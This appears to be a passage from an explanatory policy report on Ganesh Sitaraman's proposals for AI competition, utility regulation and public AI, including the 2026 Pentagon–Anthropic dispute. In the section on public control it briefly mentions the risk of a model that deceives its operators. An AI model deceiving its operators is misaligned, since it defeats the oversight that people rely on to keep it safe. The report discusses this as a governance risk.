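The strongest objection to Sitaraman's approach is that, if it succeeded in increasing competition, it could make AI less safe. If ten companies could build the most advanced models instead of three or four, each would know that it could lose customers and investors by spending an extra month on safety testing. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed such a contest with a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team decides how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, but the less care it took, the more likely a disaster is. They found that adding teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Better information about rivals can increase it too, because a leader who knows that another team is close behind has more reason to neglect safety.

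One careless developer might also be enough to cause a catastrophe. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that when a "sizable number of actors" can build powerful AI, how they do it matters enormously. He says that whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and testing, and that keeping control of a model depends on careful training and a willingness to hold it back. A further step in the argument for few developers is that if every new developer is another chance for someone to get this wrong, total risk can grow with the number of developers even if most are careful.

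A small group of companies is also easier to supervise and slow down. Governments have few people who can assess an advanced model, and could place them inside four companies more easily than inside forty. Amodei's November plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let government block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had called for slower progress in September, partly because commercial pressure can cause a "race to the bottom". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Dozens of struggling companies seem unlikely to do the same. A company with large profits can also afford safety research that one fighting for survival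 can't.

Some utility rules could directly create safety problems. A duty to serve everyone conflicts with a duty to turn away suspicious customers. Lawmakers could write a safety exception, but a company might use it to exclude rivals. A common API would make it easier to switch from a model that refuses dangerous requests to one that doesn't. These conflicts look manageable, since banks both serve the public and check their customers, but a serious bill would have to address them.

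The safety objection is strong against policies that would increase the number of frontier developers, but weak against policies that help application companies. A company that builds accounting software on someone else's model doesn't add a competitor at the frontier. Cheaper and more reliable access to chips and cloud computing might well add one, because computing power is one of the main things a new developer lacks. Separation could increase or reduce the number of frontier developers, since it would protect independent developers from self-preferencing but cut off investment from cloud companies.

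### Sitaraman's replies: liability, licences and public control

Narechania and Sitaraman say they do not aim to address every potential problem with AI, and they give no direct answer about the number of developers. But they suggest making companies lower in the stack responsible for safety. If cloud or model companies were liable for what customers did with their systems, they would have to screen those customers. Government could also require all users to have a licence, so that only trained people could get access.

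The authors admit that this safety measure might raise barriers to entry, because companies would have to pay to comply. To that extent, it works against the competition they want. Separating cloud services from model development could make the measure work better, though, because a cloud company has less reason to overlook a breach when the offender is never its own division.

Sitaraman's other reply is that the most dangerous work belongs in public hands. He and Pascal describe existential risk from AI as remote but not negligible, and they regard safety research as a public good that private companies underfund. If a model with dangerous new abilities appears, they would prefer public employees to encounter it first. Sitaraman and Pascal give three reasons:

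1. The government would probably handle the model in a closed, classified facility.
2. Companies have commercial reasons to release a system before testing it properly.
3. The government has decades of experience in guarding nuclear weapons, disease samples and state secrets.

They add that political appointees, Congress and the press would hold public employees accountable. But secrecy would make that harder, and experience guarding dangerous materials helps more against theft than against a model that deceives its operators.

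The argument has a larger gap. Sitaraman and Pascal want public AI to operate alongside private companies, which now have the strongest models and so would probably encounter a new danger first. The government could change that by building a laboratory that overtook them, but this would add another very well-funded competitor to the race. It could also forbid private companies from doing the riskiest work, which Sitaraman and Pascal do not propose.

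In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, report that Sitaraman and the legal scholar Timothy Meyer call this "presidential regulation". Meyer and Sitaraman consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. The episode supports the claim that a government can restrain a few companies quickly, but it gives the public little assurance that officials will use that power consistently.

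### Concentration as a safety risk

In the 2023 brief, Sitaraman and Narechania warned that if only one firm offered a foundation model, a fault in it could cause widespread errors, with catastrophic results in an emergency. Sitaraman and Pascal add that relying on a few companies can give one person power over government policy, and cite Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine. These are good reasons to want several suppliers, but they don't show that several suppliers would be more careful.

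Karpf describes the present market as "a handful of unencumbered tech companies" racing for customers and investors, and notes that Anthropic was winning when Amodei called for a slowdown. Having few developers has not prevented a race. But Karpf blames the lack of rules, and a larger number of unregulated developers could still make the race worse.

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The worry is that established companies will support safety rules that newcomers can't afford. This is a real risk, because mandatory tests and waiting periods can burden a small developer more than a large one. Lawmakers can reduce it by exempting small companies, as California and New York do in new laws that apply only to the largest frontier developers. The same worry applies to the licences that Sitaraman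 and Narechania suggested.

A voluntary slowdown would raise a different problem, because competitors that agree to delay their products can look like an illegal cartel. AI companies have sought immunity from the antitrust laws against collusion. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout replies that they can share safety information without colluding. She fears that a cartel would escape the pressure of lawsuits and gain political power. She would rather strengthen ordinary liability, which made cars safer and discourages investors from funding dangerous products. Hanley and Rao call the request for immunity "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

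Liability probably works well for ordinary harms. It deters less when the damage could exceed everything a company owns, because the company can't pay more than that. Amodei worries about this kind of catastrophe. But a slowdown doesn't need an antitrust exemption if Congress orders it, because the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal with each other.

Ramzanali and Lenhart propose a new agency to handle both safety testing and competition. They don't think a self-regulatory body could do the job alone. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested one modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, but FINRA enforces federal securities law under the supervision of a government agency. A single regulator for AI could guarantee companies that build AI applications equal access to computing power and require a licence for the largest training runs. It would still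 have to decide how many frontier developers are too many and when a cloud company may refuse a risky customer, two questions that Sitaraman's papers with Narechania and Pascal don't settle.

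## Public AI and the national security argument for it

Sitaraman argued for public investment in AI before he proposed utility rules for AI companies. In a New York Times op-ed, *Artificial Intelligence Is Too Important to Leave to Google and Facebook Alone*, Gansky, Martin and Sitaraman (2019) proposed that federal, state and local governments pool their data. Registered users could train AI on the pool once officials had checked that they weren't foreign agents or hackers, but they couldn't use it for personalized advertising or discrimination. Weather records would come ready for training, while more sensitive data would stay behind an interface that let people use it without learning whose it was. The op-ed also called for more public research money and, because the military did most of the government's AI development, more work on health, transport and energy.

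His later proposals focused more on computing and staff. Narechania and Sitaraman suggested public cloud computing as one safeguard while chip and cloud businesses remain under common ownership. According to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Sitaraman and Eyre's 2023 paper on government expertise proposed both the US AI Service and a broader US Technology Administration. In September 2024, Sitaraman and Pascal combined these ideas under the name "public AI". The government would build data centres, train and run its own models on them, organize its data for AI development, and hire many more technical experts. The other half of their definition is utility-style regulation of private AI companies.

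### What the government would own and run

A public system could affect prices without serving the whole market. Suppose an agency can run a translation service on its own machines for $10 million a year. A contractor that asks for $15 million will lose the work unless its product is much better. Sitaraman and Pascal expect this competition to make contractors cheaper and more punctual, even if private businesses can't use the public system. Staff who have built AI systems should also be better at judging what contractors offer. But this pressure applies only to what the government buys. To lower prices for start-ups, the government would also have to sell them computing, and enough of it to put pressure on the big cloud companies.

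It is hard to say whether the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) counts as public AI. It gives American researchers and teachers access to computing, data and models. The National Science Foundation runs it as a pilot, and in May 2025 the full version still needed approval from Congress. Sitaraman and Pascal say the NAIRR is "not truly public" because it depends on the dominant AI companies to contribute computing. The bill that first proposed it left open whether the government would own the machines.

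Sitaraman and Parek (2025) say in *The Global Rise of Public AI* that the pilot's resources are mainly private donations. Their own figures show that private companies supplied only 16 of its 36 types of resource in November 2024, but they may still be right, because that count doesn't show how much computing each type provided. Ownership may not matter to a biologist who needs a supercomputer for a week, but it matters more over time, because a company can withdraw a donation or use it to attract researchers who then find it hard to leave its cloud.

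Even a government that owned its data centres would have to buy chips, probably from Nvidia. Sitaraman and Parek acknowledge that public computing projects could entrench dominant chip makers. The designers of Dawn, a British public supercomputer at Cambridge, chose Intel chips partly to avoid this, since Intel's open software can also run on other companies' chips.

### Paying for public AI

Dodge (2024) argues in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* that a president could start a public cloud under existing law. The 1950 Act lets the president buy goods essential to national defence and put government orders ahead of private ones. Purchases above $50 million normally need congressional approval, but the president can waive that requirement by finding that a shortage would severely impair national defence.

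Money is the tighter limit. The Act's fund can hold $750 million, not counting the current year's appropriation. That would buy 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each, the top price Dodge gives, and leave nothing for buildings or electricity. Dodge cites an estimate that Microsoft needed 20,000 eight-chip units, or 160,000 chips, to add ChatGPT to Bing. The fund could pay for a useful research cloud but not a serious competitor to Microsoft. Dodge also concedes that government orders for scarce chips could displace important private uses.

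The Energy Department's FASST programme was more ambitious. It would use the department's supercomputers, data and scientists to develop AI for science, energy and national security. The president's 2025 budget requested $455 million for it. Based on Epoch AI's estimate, the industry makes that much in AI capital spending about every four hours.

Sitaraman and Pascal doubted that $455 million would be enough for FASST's aims. They answer the general objection about cost by arguing that public AI would complement private investment and concentrate on work that companies neglect. This is a good answer for a research cloud or a safety laboratory, which can be useful at a small fraction of the industry's size. It is less convincing for a public model meant to free the government from dependence on the best private ones. They give no budget for such a model.

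### Four government strategies

Sitaraman and Parek compare how governments have gone about building AI resources.

| Strategy | How it works | Examples | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsourced provision | Companies supply resources through contracts or donations | The NAIRR pilot; IndiaAI, whose partners own its 18,000 chips | Greater dependence on dominant companies |
| Networked collaboration | Government funds universities and non-profit groups | New York's Empire AI; Canada's research institutes | Difficult to match the private sector's scale |
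| State-corporate fusion | Government invests in companies and steers them | China; the United Arab Emirates | Public and private benefits are hard to tell apart |
| Public option | Government builds and runs the resource | Japan's ABCI cloud; AuroraGPT, a science model from a US national laboratory | Needs lasting investment and expertise |

Countries often mix these strategies. The United States has since moved towards state-corporate fusion by converting Intel's CHIPS Act grant into a government shareholding. *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* objects that the administration acted without legal authority and released Intel from obligations that protected taxpayers. A government can evidently own part of a technology company without getting much control or public benefit.

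### The security argument

Sitaraman and Pascal's case for public AI has four premises:

1. The United States needs advanced AI for its defence.
2. Dominant companies innovate less when they face neither competition nor regulation.
3. Relying on a few companies gives them power over the government.
4. Public AI, including regulation, would reduce both problems.

Few people dispute that the government needs AI. Armies have used it in Ukraine and Gaza, and according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), US government and defence bodies are rapidly adopting systems that act without human oversight or provide the main basis for federal decisions. But this need doesn't by itself mean the government should own the systems, since it also needs fighter jets and buys them from private companies. The case for public AI therefore depends on the claims about innovation and dependence.

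### China and the national champions

The most common objection is that America needs its largest technology companies to compete with China. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has said that breaking them up would let Chinese companies dominate. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, has said that China isn't "busy stopping things because of regulation". James Lewis, a security analyst, sees no evidence that monopolies hamper American innovation and thinks that a period of growing conflict with China is a bad time to experiment with break-ups.

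Sitaraman had answered this argument before he wrote about public AI. *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech* (Sitaraman, 2020) argued that national security is a reason to break up the big technology companies, and he repeated the case in Foreign Affairs in *Too Big to Prevail* (2020). He pointed out that the companies were trying to do more business in China. Google had announced an AI centre in Beijing, Microsoft had built a version of Windows for the Chinese government, and Facebook was absent only because officials had kept it out. Chinese policy requires companies to share technology with the military, so he thought this work probably helped China's armed forces. It also gave Beijing a way to pressure American companies, which might then lobby Washington for policies that suited China.

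Some conservatives also reject the idea that Google, Apple and Amazon are national champions. In the Heritage Foundation report *Big Tech's National Security Red Herring*, Ellis and Frederick (2022) reject it partly because of the companies' ties to China.

Sitaraman's next step is weaker. He argues that if there were many smaller companies, some would avoid China, and they would lobby for different policies. He considers the opposite possibility, that small companies with thin profit margins would need Chinese customers more, but rejects it because the existing giants were so eager to expand there. The giants' behaviour is very weak evidence of what smaller companies would do.

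The dispute over innovation is harder to settle. ITIF, a Washington think tank, reports in *Why Big Tech Matters for National Security* (2025) that the five largest American technology companies spend more than $150 billion a year on research and development, and warns that breaking them up would splinter this research. Sitaraman argued in 2020 that the companies would still be very rich after a break-up and that public research funding could fill any gap. If a break-up cut the companies' research spending by a tenth, replacing it would cost $15 billion a year, about 33 times the FASST request.

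Defenders of large companies also cite Bell Labs, the research arm of AT&T's telephone monopoly. Sitaraman and Pascal reply that AT&T was a regulated monopoly. Regulators set its rates, imposed public service duties, and allowed it the profits that paid for the laboratory. In 2020, however, Sitaraman had used AT&T as a warning. In the 1930s its inventors developed recording devices that could have become answering machines, but its managers held the devices back because they feared people would use the telephone less.

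Both accounts can be true, since a monopoly can fund good research and still suppress the results that threaten it. But together they don't help Sitaraman very much, because Bell Labs shows that a regulated monopoly can innovate, not that competition would have produced more. The legal scholar Tim Wu, whom Sitaraman cites, offers better evidence for competition, though it is one comparison between two countries and can't decide the matter. In the 1980s Japan supported its electronics giants, while a long American antitrust case made IBM cautious and left room for Microsoft and Apple. ITIF's *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China* (2024) disputes that past antitrust cases against large technology companies succeeded.

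The claim about complacent monopolists also fits parts of the AI industry poorly. Glenn Lockwood, an AI infrastructure engineer, describes the industry as one of the fiercest technology races ever. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) asks why so many people in the industry work more than 60 hours a week if there is so little competition. He is right about models, but the claim about complacency is more plausible for chip manufacturing.

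The China objection is therefore a reason to be cautious about break-ups and separation rules, which could disrupt leading companies. It is a much weaker argument against public computing, which leaves those companies intact.

### Dependence on private suppliers

Sitaraman and Pascal's main example of dependence is Musk's control of Starlink. In 2023 he acknowledged withholding the satellite service to thwart a Ukrainian attack on Russian forces. Sitaraman and Pascal warn that a contractor might also withhold a critical product from the US government over a political disagreement.

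Lockwood asks when a major technology company has ever done that. He doubts that a successful company would, because companies outlast presidents and would have to deal with the damage. Starlink shows that a private supplier can affect the course of a war, but it isn't quite the example Lockwood asks for, since Musk refused a request that would have helped Ukraine and did not cut off an American agency.

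In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world and grounded flights. Sitaraman and Pascal treat the outage as a warning about sole suppliers, but Lockwood points out that airlines could choose their security software and some used other products. The damage was widespread because so many organizations had chosen the same one. If every federal agency moved to a single public cloud, a bad update there could do similar damage. Using several independent systems would reduce this risk, and a public cloud could be one of them.

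Ordinary purchasing provides stronger evidence of dependence. In his 2020 essay, Sitaraman cited a government audit of 183 major weapons contracts that found no competition for 67% of them. Some contractors kept winning work after overcharging or supplying defective equipment. He expected the Pentagon to become locked into technology companies in the same way. A supplier can then raise its price when the contract is renewed, without threatening anyone.

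### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested the argument about dependence. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms, according to Rozenshtein (2026) in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. If it refused, Hegseth said, he would compel it under the Defense Production Act, the same law Dodge had wanted to use to build a public cloud.

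Anthropic did not give in. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, as the Washington Examiner's *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy during AI race* recounts. In August, a court in California found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September, a federal appeals court upheld Hegseth's designation 2–1.

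Sitaraman and Pascal could fairly cite this as the kind of conflict they predicted. A supplier of important military technology disagreed with the government over policy and would not yield. In a commentary for Fortune (2026), a retired general complained that the Pentagon buys access to AI but does not control it. If the government had owned a comparable model, no company could have attached conditions to its use.

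But the dispute shows how much power the government already had. It could threaten to compel Anthropic, stop all federal purchases and turn to other suppliers. Anthropic lost a very large customer. The Pentagon could drop the company because competitors existed, which supports Sitaraman's case for competitive markets more than his case for public ownership.

Utility rules might not have changed the outcome. Sitaraman and Pascal's nondiscrimination rule would also protect public agencies, but if Anthropic forbade the same uses of its models to every customer, it could argue that it was not discriminating. A rule that overrode such restrictions would go well beyond equal treatment.

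An agency could also gain control more cheaply than by building a new model if it downloaded an open one and ran it on government computers, where the developer couldn't withdraw it. But the best open models are Chinese, which makes them an awkward choice for the Pentagon. Sitaraman and Pascal explicitly set aside the debate over open models, although it directly affects how much public AI the government needs.

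### Abuse by the state

The Anthropic dispute also raises the most troubling objection to public AI, that the government might misuse it. Anthropic had objected to mass surveillance, and a government with its own model would not have needed the company's permission. Sitaraman and Pascal recognize the general danger. They mention the government's past surveillance of civil rights leaders and its bulk collection of data, and say that public AI should come with strict privacy rules and independent oversight. They don't specify who would provide that oversight or whether the overseers could stop a secret project.

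Those details matter because public AI would remove companies' power to veto government uses of AI, which also serves as a check on the government. A company's refusal is an unreliable check, since the government can look for a less scrupulous supplier. Binding law would protect people better than any contract. But Congress would need to pass that law before agencies had the new systems, because officials who already rely on a surveillance tool will resist giving it up.

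Public data presents a similar problem. Sitaraman and Parek cite research on Chinese companies that received government surveillance data to build AI tools for the state and then developed commercial AI products faster. This supports the 2019 claim that government data can help innovation, but it also shows that some of the most useful data may be the kind a democracy shouldn't collect. The op-ed proposed vetting users and giving them access through a protected interface, a more concrete response than the general call for privacy rules in 2024.

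### Staff and speed

Lockwood thinks hiring is the biggest obstacle. Sitaraman and Pascal hope for a "more affordable mission-driven staff", which Lockwood calls "patently absurd" for AI experts, whom private companies pay far more than most taxpayers would accept. Besides competitive pay, he says, the government would need a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people, or they would keep leaving for industry.

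He adds that Sitaraman and Pascal overlook a public model that already works. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation have provided national supercomputers for decades through contractors such as UT-Battelle, which runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory. He argues that these partnerships show the government can serve the public without owning every layer.

To answer doubts about the government's ability, Sitaraman and Pascal cite the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the internet and Operation Warp Speed, which accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. They regard the need to hire many technical experts as "a feature, not a bug", because they think the government should rebuild its expertise anyway. Their examples show that the government can direct huge technical projects quickly. But private contractors did much of the work on these projects, which is closer to Lockwood's model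 than to a fully public one. The Manhattan Project also didn't have to compete for physicists with a private industry racing to build the same thing.

New York's Empire AI suggests what a more modest programme can achieve. The state committed $275 million, and universities and private partners added $125 million. The first machines began operating in October 2024, six months after the state budget. Scientists at the member universities guide the technical decisions, so the state did not have to assemble its own team of leading engineers. But only researchers at those universities can use the system, so it gives them an alternative to the commercial cloud while putting little pressure on the prices cloud companies charge everyone else.
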